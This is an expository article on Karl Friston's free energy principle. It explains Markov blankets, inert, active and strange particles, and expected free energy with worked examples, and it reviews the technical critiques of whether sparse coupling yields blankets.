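# Things, agents and strange particles in Karl Friston's free energy principle

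## How a Markov blanket defines a thing

The free energy principle, developed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is a mathematical account of things that stay distinct from their surroundings. Its central notion is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes two other sets of variables statistically independent of each other. According to Friston, one can describe anything with a Markov blanket, such as a bacterium or a brain, as if its internal states minimised a statistical quantity called variational free energy, and so performed Bayesian inference (revising probabilities in the light of evidence).

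The principle began in 2006 as a theory of the brain. Friston (2013) extended it to living systems in *Life as we know it*. The earlier argument was that a system that failed to minimise free energy could not last, because its sensory states would disperse without limit. Friston now called this "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, proposing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

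In the monograph *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) dropped the restriction to life and asked what must be true of anything that stays distinguishable from everything else. He calls the introductory treatment of the physics "not rigorous" and, in a footnote, describes the whole work as an exercise in self-teaching. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that Friston co-supervised, recalls the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations.

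### Flow, noise and the steady state

The argument starts from a general description of change. Let x stand for the full state of a system, a long list of numbers such as the concentrations of chemicals in and around a cell. Then

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

where f, the flow, gives the expected direction and speed of change at each state, and ω is random noise. In Da Costa's gloss the flow sums up what we know about the motion and the noise sums up what we do not.

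Friston then assumes that the system has a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the system keeps moving but the probability p(x) of finding it in any given state x no longer changes. For example, a person's body temperature varies through the day, but the share of time it spends at each value hardly changes from month to month. The surprisal of a state is I(x) = −ln p(x), so states that the system seldom visits have high surprisal.

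At steady state the flow and the surprisal constrain each other:

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇I(x)

Here ∇I is the gradient of surprisal, which points in the direction where surprisal increases fastest, and Γ is the strength of the noise. The term −Γ∇I points towards lower surprisal, meaning more probable states. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, and Q∇I points along contours of equal probability. The −Γ∇I term is necessary because noise constantly scatters the system, and the probabilities stay constant only if the flow exactly offsets this scattering.

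For example, with one variable, if f(x) = −x and Γ = 1, the steady state is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, so the gradient is x and −Γ∇I equals −x, the original f(x).

Friston calls this the result on which most of the monograph rests. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still uses the same split of the flow to explain how an agent keeps its recognisable form after drifting into improbable states. The probable states are, by definition, the ones where the system spends most of its time. The flow leads towards them because the system is at steady state, and the system does not have to strive for them.

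### Dividing a system into four

To separate a thing from its surroundings, Friston borrows the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (those it influences) and the other parents of its children. To see why the last group is included, suppose rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass. Once we know that the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, so the sprinkler carries information about the rain although neither influences the other. The blanket of "rain" therefore has to include the sprinkler.

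Pearl's Markov blanket is a set of variables in a diagram. Friston applies the idea to the states of a physical system, a step that critics dispute, and divides those states into four groups. He uses the cell as an example.

| States | In a cell | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | the surrounding medium | internal states |
| Sensory (s) | the surface membrane | internal states |
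| Active (a) | filaments of the cytoskeleton | external states |
| Internal (μ) | the rest of the interior | external states |

Sensory and active states together form the blanket, b. The internal states and their blanket make up what Friston calls a particle, whatever its size. Influence can still travel in a circle, from the medium to the membrane, on to the interior, out through the filaments and back to the medium. What the division excludes is a short cut between inside and outside. In probabilities, the blanket condition reads

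p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the internal state gives us no more information about the external state. Friston derives this conditional independence from the absence of direct influences between internal and external states, but he needs further assumptions, chiefly that the circulating part of the flow does not couple the two. Da Costa later concluded that the proper boundary is a blanket over whole paths, or trajectories over time, rather than over states at a single moment.

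The definition does exclude some things. In 2013 Friston held that a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because the flux of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. The monograph treats the flame as a hard case, because its blanket would have to survive a constant exchange of molecules, but assumes that the blanket states are well defined over a suitable time scale. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and makes no claim about what things really are.

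### From blanket to belief

Because of the Markov blanket, the flow of the internal and active states does not depend on the external states, so averaging it over all the external states leaves it unchanged. At steady state, this average follows the gradient of the surprisal of the particle alone. Apart from the circling, internal and active states therefore move towards states that are probable for the particle, as though they were informed about surroundings that do not affect them directly.

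Fixing the blanket at a value b determines a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states, p(η | b). Doing this for every value of b gives a list of pairs, in which one can look up the distribution that goes with any given most likely internal state. In this sense, Friston says that internal states encode a belief about external states, which he writes q(η). Ramstead and colleagues, Friston among them, use "belief" and "probability density" interchangeably and set aside the ordinary sense, in which a belief has a content that can be true or false.

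Variational free energy measures how well such a belief does. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) has the relation in a compact form, here with η for the hidden state and b for the observation:

F = −ln p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket state. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the exact Bayesian answer. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and the two are equal when the belief is exact. This free energy differs from thermodynamic free energy, which is the energy available for work such as moving a piston. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) finds that Friston often conflated the two kinds of free energy in his early writings.

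In the last step, Friston defines the belief q as the exact distribution p(η | b). This makes the divergence zero, so free energy equals surprisal, and a flow down the gradient of one is also a flow down the gradient of the other. In this version, the surprisal is that of the whole particle, including its internal states. Friston grants that one could read this step as a mathematical "sleight of hand". It is useful because it gives perception and action a single description, in which internal and active states descend the same quantity.

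A second, more substantive version takes the belief to be a normal distribution whose mean depends on the most likely internal state. This distribution may only approximate the exact answer. Internal states can then lower free energy only by reducing the divergence, while active states can change the surprisal of the blanket by altering what the particle senses.

Friston asks whether everything with a Markov blanket is a kind of statistician. Unlike a statistician, who chooses a model of how the data arose and may choose a bad one, a particle has no choice of model. The system's steady-state probabilities serve as the model, and they are correct by definition. The particle never compares hypotheses, and nothing in its internal states represents the model. Friston prefers to say that an agent *is* a model of its world, rather than that it has one.

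### Three numbers

For a static example, let the external state x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the blanket b equal x plus noise of variance 1, and let the internal state m equal b plus further independent noise. Since m depends on x only through b, the blanket condition holds.

If b = 2, the most likely m is also 2. By Bayes' rule, x then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the reading of 2 because the two are equally reliable. For any b, the mean of the belief about x is half the most likely m. With the correct belief, free energy at b = 2 equals the surprisal of b, about 2.27. Changing the belief's mean from 1 to 0 while keeping its variance raises free energy to about 3.27.

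Noise in m also affects the result. If m is 3 while b is 2, halving m gives a mean of 1.5 and a free energy of about 2.52. The reading is exact for the most likely internal state but not necessarily for the state at a given moment, which is why Friston says one must average over many moments to see it.

We required very little of m to call it a belief. The variable m does not act, learn or persist, and it has no effect on x. The depth of a footprint would also qualify, with the walker's weight as x and the pressure on the ground as b. The variance of 0.5 appears nowhere in m, and we supply the rule "halve it" from our knowledge of how the three numbers are related. But m must vary with b. If m were pure noise, its most likely value would be the same for every b, and no rule could recover the belief from it. Da Costa's thesis accordingly sets out necessary and sufficient conditions for internal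 states to infer external ones.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that moves. It applies this kind of Gaussian recipe to simulated chemical spots that grow and divide, with the flux across a spot's boundary as the observation. Free energy was about −22 (a probability density can exceed 1, so its surprisal can be negative), and the median divergence was only 0.010. Over a spot's life cycle, the curves of free energy and surprisal correlated at 1.000, so free energy added almost no information beyond surprisal. A small divergence is also weak evidence of inference, because if the boundary carries little information about the outside, even a belief that ignores the boundary will be close to the exact answer. The paper adds that free energy depends on an assumed model and does not describe a system's causal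 structure.

### The simulated soup

Friston's own demonstration is a simulated "primordial soup", introduced in the 2013 paper and reused in the monograph. It contains 128 elements, which one can picture as large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that obey the Lorenz equations, a standard source of chaotic motion. Elements affect each other only within a distance of one unit. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states are similar. A general pull towards the centre keeps the soup together. With most settings, the elements fly apart, fall back and end up jostling in a cluster.

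To find a blanket, Friston records which elements influence which in a matrix A and computes A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. The sum picks out each element's children, its parents and the other parents of its children, which make up its blanket under Pearl's definition. The main eigenvector of the new matrix scores how densely each element is connected to the most interconnected cluster. Friston takes the eight highest scorers as internal, uses the matrix to find their blanket and counts the rest as external. In the monograph's simulation, the internal elements form a small rod with the blanket wrapped around it, much like a bacterium.

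Friston then tested whether the internal states of this object could be used to predict what happens outside it. He averaged internal and external states over moments when the blanket was in a similar state, searched for the combination of internal variables that correlated best with a combination of external motions, and fitted a curve to predict the external motion from the internal states. Over 512 seconds, the external motion was almost always within the 90% intervals of this prediction.

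That result is weaker than it sounds. Friston chose both the number eight and the mapping. He fitted the mapping afterwards, to the same stretch of simulation it was used to describe, after looking for the patterns most likely to fit. The 2013 paper has a better control. In it, Friston used the internal states to predict the motion of each of 82 external elements, then repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time, which destroys any real link. The original analysis predicted five elements better than the reversed one predicted any, so there is some dependence between inside and outside. That is expected in parts of one connected system, and it does not show whether the internal states hold a belief about the surroundings or are only correlated with them.

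Friston ran another experiment in 2013 that bears on whether the object holds itself together. He stopped either the internal, sensory or active elements from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, but left the mechanical forces in place. The structure broke up within 512 seconds in all three cases, while the undisturbed structure kept its shape.

### Blankets within blankets

Each molecule in the soup already had a blanket before the rod appeared. Friston generalizes this, treating larger things as made of smaller things that have their own blankets. The monograph gives a procedure for moving up a scale. It groups the states into particles, discards the internal states, and keeps only the slowly changing combinations of blanket states as the states of the next level. The fast-changing combinations become that level's noise. The new level's equation has the same form as the old one,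 flow plus noise, so the procedure can be repeated. In the soup, it turns 896 states into 128 molecules, then 18 cell-like particles, then two particles.

This also explains what the states in the opening equation are states *of*, which the equation itself doesn't specify. They are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, whose own states are formed the same way, and so on down. Friston offers no bottom level and thinks none is needed.

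Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the idea to describe organisms, from single cells to human beings, as nested boundaries that sustain themselves. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* examines how parts with their own blankets could assemble into a whole that also has one, and accepts that such a boundary need not coincide with a skin or a membrane.

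A drawback of this definition is that blankets are plentiful. Friston describes the grouping in the monograph as one of many possible for any given system, and for the soup he again specified how many internal states each particle should have. In 2013 he had already supposed that the universe probably holds an uncountable number of Markov blankets, and asked whether lifelike behaviour is therefore everywhere. His tentative answer was that living things have blankets of unusually low entropy, which keep to a small range of states. But a petrified stone also has low entropy, as he noted, and it does not act on its surroundings.

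## Inert, active and strange particles

A petrified stone and a bacterium both have Markov blankets, so a blanket alone does not make something an agent. In the monograph, Friston distinguishes inert particles from active ones by how much their internal states affect their behaviour. A particle is inert if we can discount this influence, as with planets, pendulums and "a rock on the dark side of the moon". We can predict a planet's orbit without knowing what happens beneath its surface, because the effects of its many internal motions average out. In an active or autonomous particle, such as a person, the internal states are organised enough that their influence does not average out.

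By this definition, the same object can be inert in one description and active in another. Friston describes the bacterium-like rod in his simulated soup both ways. When he discusses classical mechanics, he averages over the molecules in the rod's blanket and models the result as a ball in a bowl, with the surrounding molecules rocking the bowl. The model predicts the average motion almost exactly. If speeds are in nanometres per millisecond, the model gives the rod a mass of 136 femtograms, about a fifth that of a typical *E. coli* bacterium. When he turns to inference, he describes the same rod as having internal states that encode beliefs about its surroundings.

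*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) redefined an inert particle as one with no active states. The outside can influence its internal states through its sensory states, but its internal states cannot influence anything outside. An example would be a temperature recorder that nobody can ever open or read.

Friston and colleagues use this definition to deny that the free energy principle leads to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. Even if an inert particle's internal states did infer what is outside it, nothing the particle did could ever reveal the inference, so no observer could have evidence of it.

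This argument is about evidence, and a panpsychist could accept it while still holding that the inference occurs. It also covers fewer things than one might expect. After dark, the interior of a sun-warmed stone heats its surface, which heats the air, so the inside influences the outside. The stone is therefore inert in the 2019 sense, but not in the 2022 sense unless we neglect that heat.

### From states to paths

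The 2019 argument requires a steady state, but many living things never settle into one. A tadpole, for example, turns into a frog and does not turn back. The 2022 paper therefore assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of states.

The monograph already contained the formula for the surprisal of a path. For one variable, and leaving out a term that depends only on how the flow spreads out, it is

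∫ (dx/dt − f(x))² / 4Γ dt

dx/dt is the actual velocity, while f and Γ are the flow and the noise strength, as before. A path that follows the flow adds nothing to the integral. A path departs from the flow only when noise pushes it, and a push of a given size is less probable when the noise is weaker. For example, if f(x) = −x and Γ = 1, the flow at x = 2 carries the variable towards zero at a speed of 2. Staying at x = 2 for one unit of time adds 2²/4 = 1 to the surprisal. The formula does not require a steady state.

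Pagnoni (2023), in the favourable commentary *An exciting path ahead*, counts this as an answer to critics who had objected that organisms change drastically during their lives and still keep their identity. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2023) are less satisfied in *From Physics to Sentience*. The 2022 paper represents a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and further derivatives at a single moment, from which a Taylor series reconstructs the path nearby. That works only over a limited time. Friston and colleagues assume that the flow does not change over "some relevant time interval", but Sheikhbahaee and colleagues object that the paper never specifies how long this is or how much change would matter. They also object to calling the derivatives "generalized coordinates", because the term already has another meaning in mechanics.

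### Conservative and strange particles

A particle's blanket now separates internal from external paths. Friston and colleagues call a particle conservative if the noise on its own sensory, active and internal states is negligible, and dissipative otherwise. A conservative particle's surroundings may still be noisy. Large things tend to be conservative because the random jolts to their many parts average out.

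A strange particle is a conservative particle that meets two further conditions. Its active states do not directly influence its internal states, and its internal paths encode a belief about external and active paths together. In the same symbols as before (η external, s sensory, a active, μ internal), its equations are

dη/dt = f(η, s, a) + ω

ds/dt = f(η, s, a)

da/dt = f(s, a, μ)

dμ/dt = f(s, μ)

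where each line has its own flow f. In an ordinary particle, a would also appear in the last line. In a strange particle, the internal states drive the active states, but action affects the internal states only by way of the senses.

Since the last equation has no noise, the sensory path and a starting value determine the internal path. Once we know the sensory path, knowing the internal path adds no information about the outside or the particle's actions. The sensory states alone therefore serve as a blanket between the internal states and everything else. Friston and colleagues define the particle's belief as p(η, a | s), the probability of the external and active paths given the sensory path, and use the internal path to represent it.

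For an internal path to encode beliefs about the outside, different sensory paths must produce different internal paths. (For particles that are not strange, different blanket paths must correspond to different most likely internal paths.) If two sensory paths that meant different things about the outside led to the same internal path, that path could not encode both beliefs. Linear systems can meet this condition easily. If dμ/dt = s − μ, we can recover the sensory path from the internal one, because s = dμ/dt + μ. But if dμ/dt = s² − μ, then s and −s produce the same internal path. If the sign of s represents the direction of a push, the internal path is the same whether the push comes from the left or the right.

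Nonlinear responses are common in living things, as when a nerve cell fires only above a threshold. Yet Friston and colleagues defend the one-to-one condition for nonlinear systems only briefly, in footnotes. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) count anything with a Markov blanket as a particle, but call it "cognitive" only if its internal paths encode beliefs about the outside. They note that earlier treatments had made every particle cognitive by definition.

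### Why a particle without noise looks purposeful

The absence of noise also lets us describe a particle as though it weighed up the consequences of its actions. Let α stand for the path of its internal and active states, which Friston calls autonomous because external states do not influence them directly. The most likely autonomous path is the one with the lowest surprisal, −ln p(α). By the rules of probability, this surprisal equals the average of

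ln p(η, s | α) − ln p(η, s, α)

over the external and sensory paths that can accompany α. The first term splits into ln p(η | α) + ln p(s | η, α). Without sensory noise, the external and autonomous paths determine the sensory path, so p(s | η, α) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. (This treats paths as discrete, which keeps the algebra simple.) Rearranging the rest gives the expected free energy:

G(α) = E[−ln p(s, α)] − E[ln p(η | s, α) − ln p(η | α)]

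The first part is the expected cost, where improbable sensations and actions count as costly. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much the particle's sensations would reveal about the outside on average. The most likely path of a conservative particle therefore minimises expected cost minus expected information gain, as we might expect of an agent that is curious and seeks what it prefers. The 2019 result was weaker, because expected free energy was an upper bound on the surprisal of a future autonomous state, and the bound held only as the system approached its steady state.

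Suppose a particle takes path A with probability 0.6 and path B with probability 0.4. On path A it has one of two equally likely sensory experiences, each revealing a different external state. On path B it always has the same sensory experience.

| | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Path B | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Path A has an expected free energy of 0.51, which is −ln 0.6, and path B has 0.92, which is −ln 0.4. These are the negative logarithms of the probabilities we started with, so the particle favours A because A is more probable. Path B has the lower cost, so the particle seems to accept a higher cost in order to learn something, but this apparent curiosity comes from how we split up the expected free energy.

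Friston and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the ambiguity term in one form of expected free energy is redundant for conservative particles. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about a particle's sensations that would remain even if we knew the external path. For these particles, the information gain reduces to the entropy of the sensory paths given the autonomous path, which measures how varied the sensations are. They reply that we can count sensory noise among the external states.

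This reply lets a particle with noisy senses qualify as conservative, but learning about the noise then counts as learning about the outside, so the static on a detuned television would be highly informative. We could avoid this by separating the noise from the rest of the outside and counting only information about the rest. But then expected free energy would no longer equal the surprisal of the path, and the most likely path need not minimise it.

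### The fish that does not know it swims

All this applies to any conservative particle with active states, but a strange particle also has beliefs about its own actions. In an ordinary particle, active states influence internal states directly, so the particle does not have to infer what it is doing. In a strange particle, active states are hidden from internal states, as external states are, and the internal states can encode a belief about which actions caused the particle's sensations.

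Friston and colleagues call the free energy of this joint belief "generalised free energy". Because it covers actions as well as external events, it needs a prior probability for each course of action. By the result above, actions with lower expected free energy have higher prior probability. We can then describe the internal states as inferring what the particle is about to do, and the active states, which depend on them, as carrying it out. This is why Friston and colleagues say that hiding action from the internal states gives a particle apparent agency.

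Their example is a fish that seems, to an observer, to search for food. But the fish believes that the water carries it along "in a fortuitous and benevolent way that delivers food particles to its mouth". It has beliefs about its movements but does not know that it causes them.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define agency in this example as having active paths that depend on internal paths. But an ordinary particle's active paths can also depend on its internal paths, so the fish would have agency in this sense even if it were not strange. Strangeness gives a further reason to describe the fish as choosing, because its internal states carry information about what it does. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues similarly criticize the whole paper for using "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They want to distinguish a system driven by its own internal dynamics from one that can plan towards goals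 it explicitly represents. They also find it premature to connect strange particles with "sentience", a word the paper leaves unclear.

Other commentators were more enthusiastic about strangeness. Hohwy and Sandved-Smith (2023) titled their comment *Less is more: Strangeness affords flexibility*. Pagnoni identifies strange particles with sentient beings and argues that they must have a sense of self that extends over time. This is hard to reconcile with the fish, which does not know that it acts. Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on "Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things"*, proposes strange particles as candidates for consciousness, but reverses the definition, writing that internal states do not directly influence active ones. This would mean that the fish's internal states could not directly control its tail.

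Friston and colleagues illustrate their account with two simulations of active inference, which describes action as bringing about the sensations that an agent's model predicts or prefers. In one, a simulated arm produces handwriting. The internal states generate a sequence of predictions about how the moving arm should feel and look, and the active states move the joints until the sensations match. In the other, a simulated eye inspects a picture of a face. The model contains three hypotheses, that the face is upright, inverted or rotated. The eye makes eight movements, each to the place with the lowest expected free energy. Places it has just looked at become less attractive because little is left to learn there.

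The behaviour is lifelike, but the modellers wrote the generative models, including the handwriting movements and the three hypotheses. The simulations therefore show what a system does when someone has built it to minimise these quantities, but not that a system with a strange particle's couplings will come to have such a model. On this point they are weaker evidence than the primordial soup, where the rod at least formed without anyone designing it.

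### Is a thermostat strange?

We can test the definition on a thermostat. Let the room temperature be the external state, the temperature sensor's reading the sensory state, the controller's voltage the internal state and the heater's output the active state. The heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, the sensor changes the voltage and the voltage controls the heater. The heater affects the voltage only through the room and the sensor, so the thermostat meets the coupling condition for strangeness. We can also neglect the noise in its parts at the scale of a household appliance.

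The thermostat may still fail the one-to-one condition. If the controller switches on below 20 degrees, a reading that stays at 17 degrees and one that stays at 18 produce the same internal path. A controller whose voltage varies smoothly with the reading avoids this problem, and the thermostat is then a strange particle. Its voltage corresponds to a belief about both the room and the heater, since a rising temperature on a cold night suggests that the heater is on.

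Whether a particle is strange can depend on how we divide up its states, even when its behaviour stays the same. For example, if we add a wire from the heater to the controller, the thermostat seems to become ordinary, because the heater then influences the voltage directly, but it is strange again if we count the signal in the wire as a second sensory state.

Friston and colleagues respond to such cases by saying that a thermostat differs from a creature like us in its degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways it can vary) and its time horizon (how far its paths extend into the future). A person can plan a holiday months ahead, for example, while a thermostat responds to the current temperature. These differences are real, but neither is part of the definition of a strange particle, so strangeness is at most one part of what we ordinarily mean by agency. They also do not specify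 in the paper how many degrees of freedom or how long a horizon an agent needs.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Friston and colleagues suggest that to recognise itself as the cause of its actions, an agent may need beliefs about its own beliefs. In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) begin to develop this idea by dividing a strange particle's internal states into a higher and a lower level. The lower level can influence the higher one only through the blanket, so the higher level must infer the lower level from the particle's sensations. Since the lower level encodes part of the particle's belief about the world, the higher level has a belief about a belief. They call such a particle metacognitive, and give the example of someone who is surprised that they can no longer taste coffee and wonders what is wrong.

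In their longer paper, the same two researchers place one particle inside another. The outer particle's internal states encode beliefs about the world. The inner particle has its own blanket, and those internal states are external to it. It can act on them, and the researchers call this mental action. For example, it might raise the precision of a belief, which resembles paying attention.

The fish has beliefs about its actions but none about its internal states, so it cannot represent a connection between the two. The nested particle is meant to remove this limitation. An inner particle can have a joint belief about both, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify with the sense of agency. They measure the strength of this sense by the mutual information between internal and active paths under that belief. If the particle believes that the two are independent, the mutual information is zero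 and the particle has no sense of agency.

Mutual information, however, is symmetrical. It measures how strongly two things are statistically related, but not which one causes the other. A passenger's internal states can follow every turn of a car, and a belief that captured this connection would score highly even though the passenger is not steering. To represent itself as the cause of its actions, a particle would also need a belief about the direction of influence, which the proposed measure leaves out.

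Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose testing their measure with an existing experiment in which participants try to work out which of several moving squares on a screen they control. They predict that the measure will correlate with how people behave in this task. Before they can simulate how a particle's metacognitive beliefs change, they need to establish the exact conditions under which it has such beliefs, which they leave to future work.

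## Disputes over whether Markov blankets exist and what they show

Every kind of particle described so far has a Markov blanket. Friston originally derived the blanket from sparse coupling, in which internal and external states do not directly influence each other, but critics showed that this derivation does not hold in general. Others asked what a blanket shows about the world even when one exists.

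### Why sparse coupling is not enough

In the static example with three numbers, x influenced b, b influenced m, and b was a blanket between them. The same arrangement can fail once influence takes time. We can see this from a small calculation of our own, which does not come from the literature. Let x drive s and let s drive m, with each variable decaying at rate 1:

dx/dt = −x + ω₁

ds/dt = x − s + ω₂

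dm/dt = s − m + ω₃

The three noise terms are independent, and each adds 2 units of variance per unit time. We can think of x as the temperature outdoors, s as the temperature of a wall and m as the temperature of the room behind it, all measured from their averages and ignoring any heat that flows back out. At steady state, cov(x, s) = 1/2, cov(x, m) = 1/4, cov(s, m) = 7/8 and var(s) = 3/2. The covariance of x and m once we know s is then

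cov(x, m) − cov(x, s) cov(s, m) / var(s) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

This is not zero, so s is not a blanket, even though x never influences m directly. If the wall is at its average temperature on a hot day, it has probably been warming up, and the room, which lags behind the wall, is probably still cool. We can't infer this from the wall's present temperature alone, but we could if we knew its past temperatures. x and m are independent given the whole history of s.

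The leftover dependence is small, with a correlation of about −0.04, and it shrinks quickly as the coupling weakens. If x and s influence the next variable only a tenth as strongly, the covariance is about −0.000006.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that sparse coupling does not imply conditional independence. Their counterexample has four variables, one for each of Friston's groups. Every coupling that Friston's division allows has the same strength, and the forbidden ones are absent. Yet the external and internal states still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active states are known. They also found a system in which the external and internal states influence each other directly but are exactly independent given the sensory and active states, so conditional independence does not imply sparse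 coupling either.

Biehl and colleagues also rejected the 2013 argument that internal states perform inference. In that version, the belief depended on the internal states at each moment. They showed that a belief with the required properties need not exist and, where it does, can be arbitrarily far from the exact Bayesian answer. The 2019 monograph avoids this problem by linking the belief to the *most likely* internal state for a given blanket state, which Biehl and colleagues regard as a different theory. Because the most likely internal state can be worked out from the blanket alone, they ask why the internal states, rather than the blanket, should count as encoding the belief.

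Memory strengthens this objection. A person with closed eyes can remember where a cup is. For a blanket to hold exactly at each moment, the person's sense organs and muscles would have to carry all of the brain's information about the cup at that moment.

In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept that the first observation is "generally true". They restrict the principle to systems that have both sparse coupling and a blanket, and acknowledge that early formulations did not make this explicit. To get both, they exclude any circulating flow that couples the external and sensory states to the active and internal ones. The chain of outdoor air, wall and room does not meet this condition, so the restricted principle does not cover it.

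They also reply that the distance between the belief and the exact answer does not matter if it is the same everywhere, just as raising a whole landscape by the same height leaves its slopes unchanged. But they grant that nothing guarantees a constant distance. This leaves the claim that a system at steady state can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", but only on average.

### How many systems qualify?

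Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested these conditions on linear systems with weak coupling, where they could calculate the answers. Write C(s→η) for the strength of the direct influence of s on η. With one variable in each group, and ignoring effects of third order and above, a blanket requires

C(s→η) C(s→μ) + C(a→η) C(a→μ) = 0

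The two products must cancel or both be zero. Both are zero in a purely circular system, where the world affects the senses, the senses affect the interior, the interior affects action and action affects the world. In a strange particle, a does not directly influence μ, so the second product is zero, but the first need not be. Even the circular system generally loses its blanket when the coupling is stronger.

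The condition on circulating flow is harder to meet. To first order, the groups must form a line (external, sensory, active, internal), with each influencing its neighbours exactly as strongly as they influence it, so the senses would have to affect the world as much as it affects them. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that suitable systems occupy a very narrow range of parameters, and that living things are unlikely to be among them because they depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings.

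*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two nonlinear systems, which are relevant because living things are not linear. The first was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, in which Friston and others had earlier found a blanket by approximating the steady state with a normal distribution. Ten million simulated trajectories, analysed without that approximation, showed no blanket. The second was a network of six units that each switch between two values. When the units influenced each other symmetrically, the network was in equilibrium and had an exact blanket. When the influences were asymmetric, the dependence between inside and outside grew as the network moved further from equilibrium.

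This is awkward for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. But both systems had only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave differently.

Another objection in the 2021 paper would apply even if blankets were common. Friston's derivation concerns the average flow of the internal states over all the moments when the blanket is in a given state. The theory then uses this average to describe how the most likely internal state changes, but the two can differ because the average does not reflect how the system reached its present state. In the chain above, when s is 3, the most likely value of x is 1 and that of m is 1.75. The average flow of m is s − m, or 1.25, which is upwards. But s is falling at an average rate of 2, and the most likely m, which is always 7/12 of s, falls with it at a rate of about 1.17. Aguilera and colleagues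 give an example in which a system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the critics found an ambiguity in how the theory describes the flow of the most likely state, but argue that they misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. The other available defence is to claim only that systems perform inference on average. Aguilera and colleagues answer with an analogy from evolution. A population's behaviour might maximise fitness on average, but that would tell us little about what any one animal does next, because this depends on its own history.

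### Weak blankets

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when sparse coupling produces a blanket if the steady state is a normal distribution. For each pair of internal and external variables, a sum of products must be zero, where each product is a circulating flow multiplied by a statistical dependence. They are in "general agreement" with the critics that direct influence and conditional independence have no straightforward relationship.

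Heins and Da Costa argue in defence that real systems are large and their interactions are mostly local, so most of the flows and dependences are zero and the few that are not will rarely coincide. If there are 1,000 variables, and each list of flows and each list of dependences has only two non-zero entries, placed at random, the chance that two lists have no non-zero positions in common is about 99.6%, and the sum is then zero. But with 100 internal and 100 external variables there are 10,000 pairs to check, and about 40 of them would fail, whereas an exact blanket requires that none fail. Heins and Da Costa also acknowledge that whether blankets are rare depends on assumptions about real systems, which they leave for future work to check.

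Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, therefore weakens the requirement, conceding that the strict condition "cannot be true in general". The paper defines a "blanket index" as the sum of the leftover terms over all the pairs. The index is zero for an exact blanket and small for a weak one, but a small index does not guarantee a weak blanket, because large positive and negative terms could cancel. Sakthivadivel then argues that, among systems whose parts change at very different speeds, the proportion with a weak blanket approaches 100% as the number of variables grows.

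This is a more plausible claim about organisms, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. But whether something has a weak blanket can then depend on what we choose to measure. According to Sakthivadivel, not every variable needs a blanket: "we only need blankets on the ones we wish to measure".

### Blankets over time

Another repair is to define the blanket over paths, as Friston and colleagues do for strange particles. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue for this in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given only the present sensory and active states, but that under mild assumptions it holds given the whole history of those states. Biehl, who also led the earlier critique, agrees with the theory's supporters on this point.

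In the path version, Friston's separation of sensory from active states has a clear purpose. If internal and external states both influenced a single blanket variable, we could roughly infer their combined influence from its history. Given that history, a stronger external influence would probably mean a weaker internal one, so knowing the blanket would make the inside and outside dependent. Similarly, if we know the grass is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. Friston's division avoids this dependence because, within the blanket, external states directly influence only sensory states, and internal states directly influence only active states.

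Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles*, puts this in general terms. For a given blanket history, the log-likelihood of what happened inside and outside must be the sum of one term for the inside and one for the outside. When it isn't, conditional mutual information measures the remaining dependence. This split can fail even with sparse coupling, for example if one hidden disturbance affects both the inside and the outside.

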